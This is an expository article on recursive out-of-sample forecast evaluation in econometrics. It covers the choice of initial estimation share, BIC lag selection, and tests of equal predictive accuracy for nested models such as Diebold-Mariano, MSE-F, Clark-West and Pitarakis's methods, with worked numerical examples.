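# Recursive out-of-sample forecast comparisons: the initial estimation share and BIC lag selection

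## How a recursive forecast comparison works

A recursive out-of-sample forecast comparison is a method for judging which of two or more statistical models best predicts a time series, such as inflation, stock returns or an exchange rate. A researcher estimates each model on the first part of the data and forecasts the next observation. The researcher then adds that observation to the estimation sample, estimates the models again and forecasts the following one, repeating these steps until the data run out. The model with the smallest average squared forecast error ranks first.

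Economists like the method because it is easy to fit past data well. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression can never worsen its fit to the observations used to estimate it, so a useless variable looks harmless or even helpful by that measure. Forecasting observations not used in the estimation is a harder test. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, report that researchers generally trust out-of-sample evidence more than in-sample fit, which is more easily distorted by outliers and repeated searches through the same data.

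The researcher already has the whole data set but computes each forecast as if the later data were not yet known, so the forecasts are called "pseudo-out-of-sample". This only approximates real forecasting, because statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP. Clark and McCracken (2010) point out in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* that a forecaster of such a variable works with successive vintages of the data rather than one finished series.

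Anyone who runs a recursive forecast comparison has to decide how much data to use before the first forecast and how many past values to include in each model. Both choices can change which model ranks first, even though they seem minor. Let T be the total number of observations, R the number available before the first forecast, and P = T − R the number left to forecast. These P observations make up the evaluation sample, and the ratio ρ = R/T is the initial share.

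### The procedure step by step

The most common starting point is an autoregression, a regression of a series on its own past values. With p past values, or lags, it takes the form

y_t = β₀ + β₁·y_{t−1} + … + β_p·y_{t−p} + u_t

where u_t is the part of y_t that the lags do not explain. The number p is the lag order. An autoregression often serves as the benchmark, the simpler model that a rival must beat.

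*Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting*, a set of lecture slides for the econometrics textbook by James Stock and Mark Watson, gives a typical pair of models to compare. The benchmark regresses the quarterly change in US inflation on its own last four values, and the rival adds the last four values of the unemployment rate. The models are nested because setting the four unemployment coefficients to zero turns the larger model into the smaller. Over 1962 to 2004, the extra variables raise the adjusted R², a measure of in-sample fit, from 0.18 to 0.34. This does not establish that they would have improved forecasts made during those years, which a recursive comparison tests as follows.

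1. Fix R. Observations 1 to R form the first estimation sample, and the first forecast origin, the date at which a forecast is made, is t = R.
2. Fit the model with every lag order from zero up to some maximum, using only data up to t. Compute BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, for each order and keep the order with the lowest value.
3. Estimate the coefficients of the chosen version on the same data.
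4. Forecast the next observation, y_{t+1}.
5. Compare the forecast with the actual value and record the error, e_{t+1}.
6. Add y_{t+1} to the estimation sample, move the origin forward by one and return to step 2. Stop after the forecast of y_T.
7. Do the same for the rival model, over the same dates. Average each model's squared errors over the P forecasts to obtain its mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, and compare the two.

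If a researcher applies this to the 172 quarters of inflation data in the slides, with R = 86 and so ρ = 0.5, the first estimation sample runs from the first quarter of 1962 to the second quarter of 1983, and the first forecast is for the next quarter. With lag orders from zero to six, the benchmark alone requires seven regressions at each origin, or 602 across the 86 origins. The selected lag order may differ from one origin to the next. It may also differ between the two models at the same origin, in which case they are no longer strictly nested at that origin.

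Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, applied the procedure to 170 monthly US macroeconomic series covering 1959 to 2002. At every origin, they reselected the lag order and re-estimated the coefficients using all data from the start of the sample to that date. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, and forecasting more than one month ahead requires a choice between iterated and direct forecasts. An iterated forecast uses a one-month-ahead model and feeds its own forecasts back in until it reaches the target month. A direct forecast comes from a regression of the value h months ahead on today's data. The direct regression at origin t can use only targets that had occurred by t, so its most recent predictors are h months old. With either method, a horizon of h months leaves P − h + 1 forecasts to score instead of P.

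### Choosing the lag order

More lags reduce the risk of leaving out something useful, but every additional coefficient brings estimation error into the forecast. An information criterion puts a price on each coefficient. For an autoregression fitted to n observations, with SSR the sum of its squared residuals, the two usual criteria are

BIC(p) = log(SSR/n) + (p + 1)·log(n)/n

AIC(p) = log(SSR/n) + (p + 1)·2/n

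AIC stands for Akaike information criterion. As p rises, the first term falls and the second rises, and the researcher picks the order that minimizes their sum. The number of coefficients is p + 1 because it includes the intercept. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, writes BIC on a different scale, as k·ln T − 2·ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, and calls it the Schwarz information criterion (SIC). For regressions with normally distributed errors, the two versions rank models in the same order.

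Log n exceeds 2 once a sample has eight or more observations, so in practice BIC always penalises a lag more heavily than AIC does. The slides give the values for the change in US inflation over the 172 quarters:

| Lags | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 1.095 | 1.067 | **0.955** | 0.957 | 0.986 | 1.016 | 1.046 |
| AIC | 1.076 | 1.030 | 0.900 | **0.884** | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.918 |
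| R² | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.181 | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.204 |

BIC is lowest at two lags and AIC at three. The third lag lowers log(SSR/n) by about 0.028, which is more than the AIC penalty for an extra coefficient (2/172, or 0.012) but slightly less than the BIC penalty (log(172)/172, or 0.030).

The BIC penalty for each additional lag also shrinks as the sample grows, so the choice of R affects how many lags BIC selects. At the first forecast origin in the example, with 86 quarters of data, another lag must lower log(SSR/n) by 0.052 for BIC to include it. At the last origin, with 171 quarters, 0.030 is enough. If the third lag kept improving the fit by the same 0.028, BIC would include it at about 190 quarters. A recursive comparison with a small R therefore evaluates many forecasts from models with very few lags, even if BIC would choose a longer model by the end of the sample.

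Statistical theory does not settle whether BIC or AIC is better. If the true lag order is finite and within the range considered, BIC selects it as the sample grows, while AIC can keep selecting too many lags. But Diebold notes that when none of the candidates is the true model, AIC selects the best available approximations in large samples. Few economists believe that an autoregression with a handful of lags is the true model of inflation. Marcellino and colleagues tried both criteria with 0 to 12 lags. They also included models fixed at 4 and 12 lags, because selecting the order from limited data adds uncertainty.

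In step 2, each lag uses up an observation at the start of the sample, so unless the researcher holds the sample fixed, models with more lags are fitted to fewer observations and their information criteria are not comparable. *Lag Length Selection Using Information Criteria*, a chapter of an open online textbook, illustrates this with autoregressions for US GDP growth. BIC is 2.3486 with one lag and 2.3475 with two, so the chapter selects two. But R² falls from 0.1604 with five lags to 0.1591 with six, which cannot happen if both regressions use the same observations. The BIC difference of 0.0011 is too small to rely on when the samples differ. Marcellino and colleagues avoided the problem by setting aside the first 12 observations as lags for every model.

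### Recursive, rolling and fixed schemes

Adding observations without dropping any is only one way to update the estimates. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish three:

- Under the recursive scheme, the estimation sample always starts at the first observation and grows by one at each origin. Many authors call this an expanding window.
- Under the rolling scheme, the researcher also re-estimates at each origin, but always on the latest R observations. The oldest one drops out as a new one comes in.
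- Under the fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the coefficients once, on observations 1 to R, and uses them for every forecast.

At the last origin of the inflation example, the recursive sample holds 171 quarters. The rolling sample runs from the second quarter of 1983 to the third quarter of 2004 and shares only one quarter with the sample used to estimate the fixed coefficients.

Hansen and Timmermann observe that the recursive scheme makes the most efficient use of the data in a stationary environment (where the statistical behaviour of the data does not change over time). But economic relationships do change. The Stock and Watson slides report a break in the relation between US inflation and unemployment, estimated at the last quarter of 1981. At the final origin, the recursive sample would still contain 79 quarters from before that break, while the rolling sample would contain none.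 However, the rolling scheme's coefficients never become more precise, however long the data set.

### Testing whether the difference is luck

One of the two MSFEs will almost always be lower, even if the models are equally good. Francis Diebold gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professional forecasters, with a mean squared error of 1.80, and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds, with a mean squared error of 1.92. The survey's lower error may be due to chance. The standard way to check is the Diebold-Mariano test, which Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

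The test works with the loss differential, the gap between the two squared errors at each date:

d_t = e²_{1,t} − e²_{2,t}

If the forecasts are equally accurate, its expected value is zero. The statistic divides the average differential over the P forecasts by an estimate of that average's standard error:

DM = d̄ / σ̂(d̄)

In large samples, DM follows a standard normal distribution when the two forecasts are equally accurate, so a researcher can reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if DM is beyond ±1.96. The standard error has to allow for correlation between differentials at nearby dates. A researcher can compute DM as the t-statistic from a regression of d_t on a constant, using standard errors robust to this correlation.

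The Diebold-Mariano test assumes only that the loss differential is covariance stationary. This means that its mean and variance are the same at every date, the covariance between its values at two dates depends only on how far apart the dates are, and the variance is finite and greater than zero. The test does not depend on a model, so it applies equally to forecasts from surveys, market prices and expert judgment. Diebold stresses that he and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, not the models behind them.

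Most users compare models with estimated coefficients, which casts doubt on the assumption that the loss differential behaves the same way throughout the evaluation sample. The expected squared error of a forecast is the variance of the unpredictable part, u, plus a contribution from errors in the estimated coefficients. Under the recursive scheme, this contribution shrinks as the estimation sample grows, so the loss differential may behave differently at the end of the evaluation sample than at the start.

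*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (2020) illustrates the problem with a series that is pure noise with mean zero and variance one. The first forecast is the average of all t observations so far, and the second is 1/√t. Both have an expected squared error of 1 + 1/t, so they are equally accurate on average at every date. But the variance of the loss differential is roughly 8/t, about ten times as large after 20 observations as after 200. A related test has the null hypothesis that the two forecasts are equally accurate given what the forecaster knows at each date. Under an expanding window, that hypothesis cannot hold in this example, and the test rejects too often if the window starts early in the sample.

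Diebold accepts that expanding samples make the loss differential nonstationary, but thinks the effect may be small enough to ignore. That seems reasonable if R is large, since the coefficients then hardly move during the evaluation sample. It is harder to defend if the comparison begins after a few dozen observations. Researchers can check by plotting the loss differential and testing it for trends and breaks. Nested models violate the assumption more severely. Pitarakis (2020) explains in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* that if the extra coefficients are truly zero, the two models have identical errors in the limit, so the variance of the loss differential goes to zero.

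### How researchers choose R

There is no accepted rule for choosing R, the size of the first estimation sample. Clark and McCracken call the literature "largely silent" on the matter, and Hansen and Timmermann likewise found no broadly accepted guidelines. A larger R gives more precise coefficients and probably better forecasts, but leaves fewer forecasts to evaluate.

Many researchers set a minimum number of years for the initial estimation sample. Marcellino and colleagues used the first 20 years where they could. Most of their series begin in January 1959 and their forecasts in January 1979, so ρ is a little over 0.45. For series that began later, they delayed the first forecast if necessary until every regression had at least 120 monthly observations. *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (2026), a study of gaps between currency and interest-rate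 markets since the global financial crisis, uses a much shorter minimum. It starts with three years of data and forecasts each of the next 15 calendar years, so ρ is about 0.17.

Others reserve the last part of the data, often 10 or 20 years, for evaluation. A calendar date can also set the split. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) sets the first forecast origin at January 1980, uses the forecasts up to December 1999 to choose the model's settings, and tests the model only on the later ones, up to December 2024.

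A third convention is to use a fixed fraction of the sample. Theorists usually assume one because their results hold R/T constant as T grows. Equal splits are fairly common in applied work, but the shares vary widely. Clark and McCracken found ratios of P to R from 0.05 to 10 in published studies, which correspond to initial shares from 0.95 down to 0.09.

Some researchers report several splits side by side. In a 2006 paper, Clark and McCracken first estimated on 1958–1976 and forecast 1977–1989, then estimated on 1958–1989 and forecast 1990–2003. The initial shares were about 0.6 and 0.7, but they used the two splits to see whether a model that forecast well in one period still did so in the next. Reporting every split also gives readers some protection against split mining, in which a researcher tries several initial shares and publishes the one that most favours a model.

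In a short series, every choice of R may be bad. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) notes that long estimation samples leave too few forecasts for a test to detect real differences, while short ones can produce erratic estimates. Instead of splitting the data by time, that study predicted each year from a model fitted to all the other years, including later ones. This uses the data more fully, but the results no longer show how well a forecaster would have done at the time.

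Comparing initial shares across papers also requires checking the notation. In both of Clark and McCracken's surveys, π is the limit of P/R, so ρ = 1/(1 + π). Pitarakis writes π₀ for the share of the sample before the first forecast, which is ρ. With 200 observations, a value of 0.25 puts the first forecast after 160 observations in Clark and McCracken's notation and after 50 in Pitarakis's.

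## A constant mean against a zero forecast: the effect of the initial share

The effect of R is easiest to work out when there is only one coefficient to estimate. Hansen and Timmermann start from a series that consists of a constant and noise:

y_t = μ + u_t

The noise u_t has mean zero and variance σ², and is independent across dates. The benchmark always forecasts zero, and the rival forecasts ȳ_t, the average of the t observations so far. A researcher could use this pair to examine whether an exchange rate drifts in one direction, with the benchmark predicting no change and the rival predicting the average past change. The models are nested, and μ is the rival's extra coefficient.

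If μ is zero, the rival model has an unnecessary parameter. In this example, we can calculate how much that parameter reduces forecast accuracy on average, how much chance can increase or decrease that loss, and how both depend on ρ.

### The cost of a useless parameter

After t observations, the average ȳ_t has variance σ²/t. The next observation is independent of it, so the rival's expected squared error is σ² + σ²/t, while the benchmark's is σ². The rival therefore expects to lose by σ²/t at each forecast origin. Adding up these losses from the first origin to the last gives

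σ²·[1/R + 1/(R+1) + … + 1/(T−1)] ≈ σ²·log(T/R) = σ²·log(1/ρ)

because a sum of 1/t terms is close to the area under the curve 1/t. With T = 200 and R = 100, the sum in brackets is 0.696 and log 2 is 0.693. The benchmark's squared errors over these 100 forecasts add up to about 100σ², so the useless parameter raises total squared error by about 0.7%.

The total squared error added by estimating the mean depends on ρ but not on the sample length T. Doubling T at a fixed ρ gives twice as many forecasts, but each adds half as much error. Starting the forecasts earlier raises the total, from 0.22σ² at ρ = 0.8 to 1.61σ² at ρ = 0.2, because there are more forecasts and the earliest ones use the least data.

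In larger regressions, each unnecessary coefficient adds the same amount to the expected total loss. McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, derived a loss equivalent to k·σ²·log(1/ρ) for k unnecessary coefficients. (His formula is −½·k·ln(1+π), because he divides the loss by 2σ² and writes π for P/R.) Ten unnecessary coefficients would add 6.9σ² at ρ = 0.5. Under the rolling and fixed schemes, every forecast uses only R observations, so each unnecessary coefficient adds σ²·(1−ρ)/ρ. At ρ = 0.2 that is 4σ², compared with 1.61σ² under the recursive scheme.

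### Why normal critical values fail

If μ is zero, the loss differential that goes into the Diebold-Mariano test is

d_{t+1} = y²_{t+1} − (y_{t+1} − ȳ_t)² = 2·ȳ_t·y_{t+1} − ȳ_t²

Both terms contain ȳ_t, which approaches zero as the estimation sample grows. The variance of the differential is roughly 4σ⁴/t, so it approaches zero too.

This undermines the standard justification for using normal critical values with estimated models, which Kenneth West provided in 1996. As Clark and McCracken explain, West showed that the average loss differential, multiplied by √P, is approximately normal around its expected value in large samples. Its variance, Ω, has three components:

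- the variance that the differential would have if the forecaster knew the true coefficients
- the variance due to errors in the estimated coefficients
- the covariance between the two

Under the recursive scheme, the second component has a weight of 2·[1 − ρ·log(1/ρ)/(1−ρ)]. This is 1.20 at ρ = 0.2, 0.61 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.21 at ρ = 0.8, so estimation error matters less when the first estimation sample is large. The second component is zero if the researcher estimates the models by least squares and also compares them by squared error. Small mistakes in the coefficients then have almost no effect on expected loss, because least squares has already minimised it, so the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test needs no correction.

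But West's result requires Ω to be positive. This is usually true if one model forecasts inflation from unemployment and the other from money growth, because their errors differ even when the coefficients are known. For nested models with useless extra coefficients, those errors are identical, so the first component of Ω is also zero, which makes Ω itself zero.

The effect on the Diebold-Mariano statistic depends on how the researcher computes the standard error. If it comes from the sample variance of the differentials, the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate, and the statistic converges to a non-normal distribution. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, note that if the standard error instead allows for correlation over more lags as P grows, the denominator shrinks more slowly than the numerator. The statistic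 then converges to zero. In both cases, a researcher who uses normal critical values will reject a true null hypothesis too rarely and will overlook some useful predictors.

### The distribution of the scaled difference

The solution is to stop dividing by the standard error. Clark and McCracken use the name MSE-F for the total loss differential divided by the larger model's MSFE:

MSE-F = P·(MSFE₁ − MSFE₂)/MSFE₂

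Model 1 is the benchmark and model 2 the larger model, so positive values favour the larger model. McCracken derived the large-sample distribution of this kind of statistic as a combination of integrals of Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time), which he had to simulate to obtain critical values. Hansen and Timmermann found that the integrals reduce to a much simpler expression. In the example, if μ is zero, MSE-F has the same distribution in large samples as

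√(1−ρ)·(Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The term log ρ is negative and equals the expected cost of the useless parameter, in units of σ². The difference Z₁² − Z₂² represents luck, which is equally likely to favour either model and averages zero. The factor √(1−ρ) reduces the role of luck when the evaluation sample is a small part of the data.

Hansen and Timmermann prove this with stochastic calculus, but ordinary algebra is enough to see why it holds in this example. The total differential is exactly

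Σd = T·ȳ_T² − R·ȳ_R² − Σ e²_{2,t+1}/(t+1)

where the sums run over the forecast origins from R to T−1 and e_2 is the rival's forecast error. Divided by σ², the term T·ȳ_T² is the squared t-statistic for a zero mean in the full sample, and R·ȳ_R² is the same statistic for the first R observations. The final sum approaches σ²·log(1/ρ). The two squared t-statistics are correlated because the full sample includes the first R observations. Rewriting their difference in terms of independent variables produces the factor √(1−ρ).

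If the larger model has k useless parameters instead of one, the distribution is the sum of k independent copies of this expression. With k = 2, the luck term follows a Laplace distribution, which has a simple formula for its tails. The critical value for a test at level α is

c = 2·[log ρ − √(1−ρ)·log(2α)]

For a 5% test, log(2α) is log(0.1), or −2.303. At ρ = 0.5, the critical value is therefore 2·(−0.693 + 0.707 × 2.303) = 1.87. There is no equally simple formula for one parameter, but the 95th percentile of Z₁² − Z₂² is about 3.19, which gives c = 3.19·√(1−ρ) + log ρ. The table applies both results to a data set of 200 observations:

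| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (P) | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Expected cost per useless parameter, in units of σ² | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Scale of the luck term, √(1−ρ) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 5% critical value, one extra parameter | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| 5% critical value, two extra parameters | 0.90 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
| Excess of the benchmark's MSFE needed to reject, two extra parameters | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

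The critical value for two parameters rises until ρ is about 0.57 and then falls. It is lower at low ρ because estimating the parameters is expected to reduce forecast accuracy more, and at high ρ because the statistic varies less by chance. The last row is the critical value divided by P. A 2% improvement in MSFE would be significant at the 5% level if forecasting started after 100 observations, but not after 160.

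If forecasting starts very early, the critical value can be negative. With two extra parameters and ρ = 0.1, it is −0.24. A researcher could then reject the hypothesis that the extra variables are useless even though the larger model had the higher MSFE. This is reasonable because two useless parameters would be expected to raise the sum of squared forecast errors by 4.6σ², so a larger model whose sum is only 0.1σ² higher has done much better than it would have if they were useless.

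Before this formula was available, researchers relied on tables that McCracken produced by simulation and published in 2007. According to Hansen and Timmermann, the simulated values are close enough to the exact ones that the differences are unlikely to change a conclusion. At ρ = 0.5, with two extra parameters, McCracken's 5% value is 1.80 and the exact value is 1.87, so a test that uses McCracken's value has a true size of about 5.3%. The formula's main advantage is that it also covers cases outside the tables.

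A researcher can also make the critical value independent of ρ by calculating (MSE-F − k·log ρ)/√(1−ρ). Under the null hypothesis, this statistic has the same large-sample distribution for every initial share. Its 5% critical value is 3.19 with one extra parameter and 4.61 with two.

### Power and the initial share

Now suppose μ is not zero but c·σ/√T, so the true mean is c full-sample standard errors from zero. Using the correct mean instead of zero lowers the expected squared error by μ² per forecast, or by c²·(1−ρ)·σ² in total over the evaluation sample. Estimating the mean still raises the expected total by σ²·log(1/ρ). The rival therefore has the lower expected MSFE only if c exceeds 1.42 at ρ = 0.2, 1.18 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.06 at ρ = 0.8.

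One might conclude that a late start makes it easier to detect a true mean, but the opposite is the case. Hansen and Timmermann show that the test's power falls as ρ rises. For a true mean three standard errors from zero, which is 0.21σ with 200 observations, the limit distribution implies the following chances of rejecting the zero forecast at the 5% level:

| Initial share (ρ) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
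|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 77% | 67% | 52% |

The algebra for the total differential explains the decline. Apart from the term for estimation error, MSE-F is the squared t-statistic from the full sample minus the one from the first R observations. A non-zero mean raises the full-sample statistic by c² on average and the other by ρ·c², so at ρ = 0.8 the comparison subtracts four-fifths of the evidence that the mean is not zero. MSE-F also varies less by chance as ρ rises, but this only partly offsets the loss. Once MSE-F is rescaled so that chance variation has the same spread at every ρ, a non-zero mean raises it by c²·√(1−ρ) on average, which still falls as ρ rises.

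Applied researchers often prefer a large estimation sample. Hansen and Timmermann conclude that this preference is hard to justify with this test, and they add that a search over split dates is most likely to produce a false positive when the evaluation sample is short.

However, this result does not justify making R as small as possible, because the calculation assumes that μ never changes and that R is large enough for the large-sample distribution to be accurate. Forty observations may be plenty for estimating a mean but far too few for a regression with a dozen lags. In the example, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 10 percentage points of power, which may not be worth it if the early forecasts come from erratic estimates.

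### Conditions for the simple formula

Hansen and Timmermann's results apply to models that a researcher estimates recursively by least squares and compares by squared error. They require:

- **Stable relationships.** The variances and covariances of the variables are the same throughout the sample, so the true regression coefficients do not change. Dependence between distant observations must also fade quickly enough.
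- **Unpredictable errors.** For forecasts h periods ahead, the products of the errors and the extra predictors must be uncorrelated at dates h or more periods apart. Otherwise the limit distribution contains an additional bias term.
- **A fixed specification.** Each model contains the same variables at every forecast origin. If BIC chooses a new lag order at each origin, the number of extra parameters may change along the way, and the formula does not say which k to use.
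- **An initial share away from zero and one.** As T grows, both the estimation sample and the evaluation sample must grow with it.

The simple form of the distribution also requires homoskedasticity, meaning that the variance of the errors does not depend on the predictors. Without it, each extra parameter has its own weight, λ, which multiplies both the luck term and the cost. For a one-step forecast with a single extra predictor x, which has mean zero and is unrelated to the benchmark's predictors, the weight is

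λ = E(x²u²)/[E(x²)·σ²]

If x tends to be far from its mean in volatile periods, as is likely to be common in financial data, λ is greater than one. With λ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the correct 5% critical value is 3.13 instead of 1.56, and a researcher who used 1.56 would reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann show how to estimate the weights from the data, but the researcher then generally needs simulation to find the critical value. Forecasts several steps ahead cause a similar difficulty because their errors overlap.

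### Critical values for nested models

A rejection of equal accuracy with MSE-F is easy to misread because equal accuracy can refer to either of two null hypotheses, which Clark and McCracken distinguish. The population-level hypothesis is that the models would forecast equally well if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. For nested models, this means that the extra coefficients are zero. The finite-sample hypothesis is that the models forecast equally well with coefficients estimated on the available data. It sets a higher standard for the larger model, whose extra coefficients must be far enough from zero to make up for the forecast error added by estimating them.

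In the example with T = 200 and ρ = 0.5, a true mean of 0.05σ violates the population-level hypothesis. But using the true mean reduces the expected sum of squared forecast errors over the evaluation sample by only 0.25σ², while estimating it adds 0.70σ². A forecaster would therefore do better to forecast zero.

McCracken's critical values are for the population-level hypothesis. The test is one-sided because extra variables cannot make a model worse if the forecaster knows their true coefficients. McCracken also provided critical values for the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic, which Clark and McCracken call MSE-t in this setting, so researchers can keep that statistic and replace only the normal critical values. McCracken found that the F-type statistic tends to be more powerful when the evaluation sample is relatively short and there are few extra parameters, while the t-type statistic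 tends to be more powerful when the sample is longer and there are many extra parameters.

Clark and McCracken extended this approach to encompassing tests, which examine whether the larger model's forecasts contain any useful information that the benchmark's do not. These tests average the product e₁·(e₁ − e₂) instead of the difference in squared errors. In the example, e₁ is y_{t+1} and e₁ − e₂ is ȳ_t, so the product is ȳ_t·y_{t+1}. Its expected value is zero if μ is zero, so the average needs no correction for the error in estimating the mean. However, the distributions are still not normal, and the critical values depend on ρ and k as before.

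### The Clark-West adjustment

In 2007, Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a simpler solution, which was to remove the estimation cost from the larger model's squared errors and continue to use normal critical values. Their adjusted loss differential is

d*_{t+1} = e²_{1,t+1} − [e²_{2,t+1} − (e_{1,t+1} − e_{2,t+1})²]

The term added back is the squared difference between the two forecasts. In the example, this is ȳ_t², whose expected value is σ²/t when μ is zero, exactly the amount by which the rival expects to lose. The adjusted differential becomes

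d*_{t+1} = 2·ȳ_t·y_{t+1} − ȳ_t² + ȳ_t² = 2·ȳ_t·y_{t+1}

For instance, if the average so far is 0.1 and the next observation is 0.5, the benchmark's squared error is 0.25 and the rival's is 0.16. The ordinary differential is 0.09, and the adjustment raises it to 0.10. The researcher calculates d* at every date, divides the average of d* by the standard error of that average, and compares the result with a one-sided normal critical value (1.645 at the 5% level).

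The adjusted differential is twice the product used in the encompassing test, so the Clark-West test is an encompassing test with more convenient critical values. The adjustment corrects the mean, but the variance of the differential still approaches zero, so the statistic is not exactly normal even in large samples. Pitarakis simulated the test for a series of pure noise and a rival model with one useless predictor. At a nominal level of 10%, the Clark-West test rejected about 5% of the time, in line with Clark and West's own simulations, while the unadjusted Diebold-Mariano test rejected far too rarely. The Clark-West test is conservative but usable, and computing it is much easier than simulating a critical value.

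The null hypothesis is again the population-level one. With a true mean of 0.05σ, T = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the ordinary differentials add up to −0.45σ² on average, which favours the zero forecast, while the adjusted ones add up to +0.50σ². A significant Clark-West statistic is evidence that the extra variable has some predictive content, but not that including it would have produced better forecasts, so researchers should report the unadjusted MSFEs as well.

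### Comparing different segments

Pitarakis's 2020 method measures the two MSFEs over different parts of the evaluation sample, which makes the large-sample distribution exactly normal. For example, a researcher might average the benchmark's squared errors over all P forecasts but the larger model's over only the first 90%. If the extra coefficients are zero, the squared errors no longer cancel out, so the variance of the difference between the MSFEs does not disappear.

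In general, the benchmark's average covers the first λ₁P forecasts and the larger model's the first λ₂P, where λ₁ and λ₂ are unequal fractions. The statistic is

S = √P·[MSFE₁(λ₁) − MSFE₂(λ₂)] / (σ̂_u²·√v), with v = |λ₁ − λ₂|/(λ₁·λ₂)

where σ̂_u² here stands for the estimated long-run standard deviation of the squared errors. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.9, v is 0.11. A second version averages the statistic over a range of values of λ₁, which avoids relying on a single segment. The null hypothesis is equal accuracy at the population level, and the test remains valid if the predictors are highly persistent.

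Pitarakis recommends adding the Clark-West adjustment, which does not change the large-sample null distribution but increases power. In simulations at a nominal level of 10%, the adjusted test with λ₂ = 0.8 rejected a true null hypothesis 10.6% of the time with 500 observations and 10.5% with 1,000. When the error variance changed over time and the test did not account for this, rejection rates rose to about 17%. In one case with 1,000 observations, a robust standard error lowered the rate from 16.5% to 11.8%.

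Pitarakis's test is less powerful than MSE-F in exchange for this convenience. MSE-F can detect extra coefficients that shrink in proportion to 1/√T as the sample grows, whereas with stationary predictors Pitarakis's test can detect only those that shrink no faster than 1/T^(1/4). The difference is already noticeable in moderate samples. For a mean three standard errors from zero, with normal errors, T = 500, ρ = 0.5, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.9, Pitarakis's formula gives power of about 33% at the 5% level with the adjustment and 15% without it. The power of MSE-F in the same case is 67%.

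The test is also sensitive to changes in volatility. If the extra coefficients are zero, the difference between the two MSFEs in this example is essentially one-tenth of the gap between the average squared error in the last 10% of the evaluation sample and the average in the first 90%. A crisis near the end of the sample could therefore produce a rejection even if the extra variables were useless. Pitarakis rules this out by assuming that the average squared error is constant. If that average does undergo a lasting change, a robust standard error does not correct for it.

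### An encompassing test with split averages

Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, applies a related idea without leaving out any forecasts. The null hypothesis is that the larger model's forecasts add nothing to the benchmark's at the population level, or E[e₁·(e₁ − e₂)] = 0. The sample version of this expectation is the mean of e₁² minus the mean of e₁·e₂. The test uses the ordinary mean for e₁². For e₁·e₂, it splits the evaluation sample into two unequal parts and gives the mean of each part equal weight.

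If the first part contains 40% of the forecasts, each of them receives a weight of 1.25, and each of the others receives 0.83. The unequal weights prevent the two averages from cancelling out exactly, so the statistic is normal in large samples. The test has more power when the split is close to the middle, but a split exactly in the middle makes the weights equal, and the averages can then cancel out again.

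Pitarakis simulated the test with an initial share of 0.25 and samples of 250 to 1,000 observations. At a nominal level of 10%, it rejected a true null hypothesis between 8.9% and 12.5% of the time for one-step forecasts. The rate reached 14.8% at longer horizons in the smallest samples. The test had much more power when the extra predictor was more persistent. With 500 observations, a true coefficient of 0.2 and 45% of the forecasts in the first part, it detected a predictor with an autocorrelation of 0.25 in 41% of simulations, and one with an autocorrelation of 0.9 in 95%. When the first part held only 30% of the forecasts, these rates fell to 19% and 54%.

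An application to inflation illustrates both the population-level hypothesis and the importance of the split. Pitarakis forecast inflation one year ahead in 23 countries, using quarterly data for 1970 to 2023 and ρ = 0.25. The benchmark was an autoregression with a lag order chosen by BIC, and the rival added average inflation across the countries. The rival had the lower root mean squared error in 16 of the 23 countries. Three others are harder to interpret:

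| | Rival's error relative to the benchmark's | p-value, 40% split | p-value, 45% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.001 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Denmark | 1.008 | 0.431 | 0.000 |
| Austria | 1.046 | 0.113 | 0.032 |

In all three cases, the rival's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the benchmark's, yet the test with a 45% split rejected the hypothesis that global inflation added nothing. This can happen because the test concerns the population, not the forecasts actually made. With a 40% split, however, none of the three results is significant at the 5% level. A researcher who uses this test should fix the split in advance or report results for several splits. Like the earlier test, this one is sensitive to volatility. When fewer than half of the forecasts are in the first part, larger errors late in the sample raise the statistic. The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 fell near the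 end of these evaluation samples and may have contributed to some of the rejections.

### Adding random noise

The previous methods assume that the researcher knows the models are nested. It is often less clear whether the variance of the loss differential will disappear. Two models may use different predictors that have no predictive value, so their population errors are the same even though neither model contains the other. Corradi and colleagues call such models overlapping and include nested models as a special case.

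Their test adds artificial random noise to the Diebold-Mariano statistic. The researcher draws P independent standard normal values, ε_t, and calculates

DM* = [√P·d̄ + η·Σε_t/√P] / √[σ̂²_d + η²·Σε²_t/P]

where d̄ is the average loss differential and σ̂²_d is its estimated long-run variance. The number η controls the amount of noise and approaches zero as the sample grows. If the models are clearly different, the noise becomes negligible and DM* behaves like the ordinary statistic. If the variance of the differential approaches zero quickly, the noise dominates, and because the noise is normal, so is the statistic. Corradi and colleagues choose η from the data to balance the loss of power in the first case against errors in size in the second.

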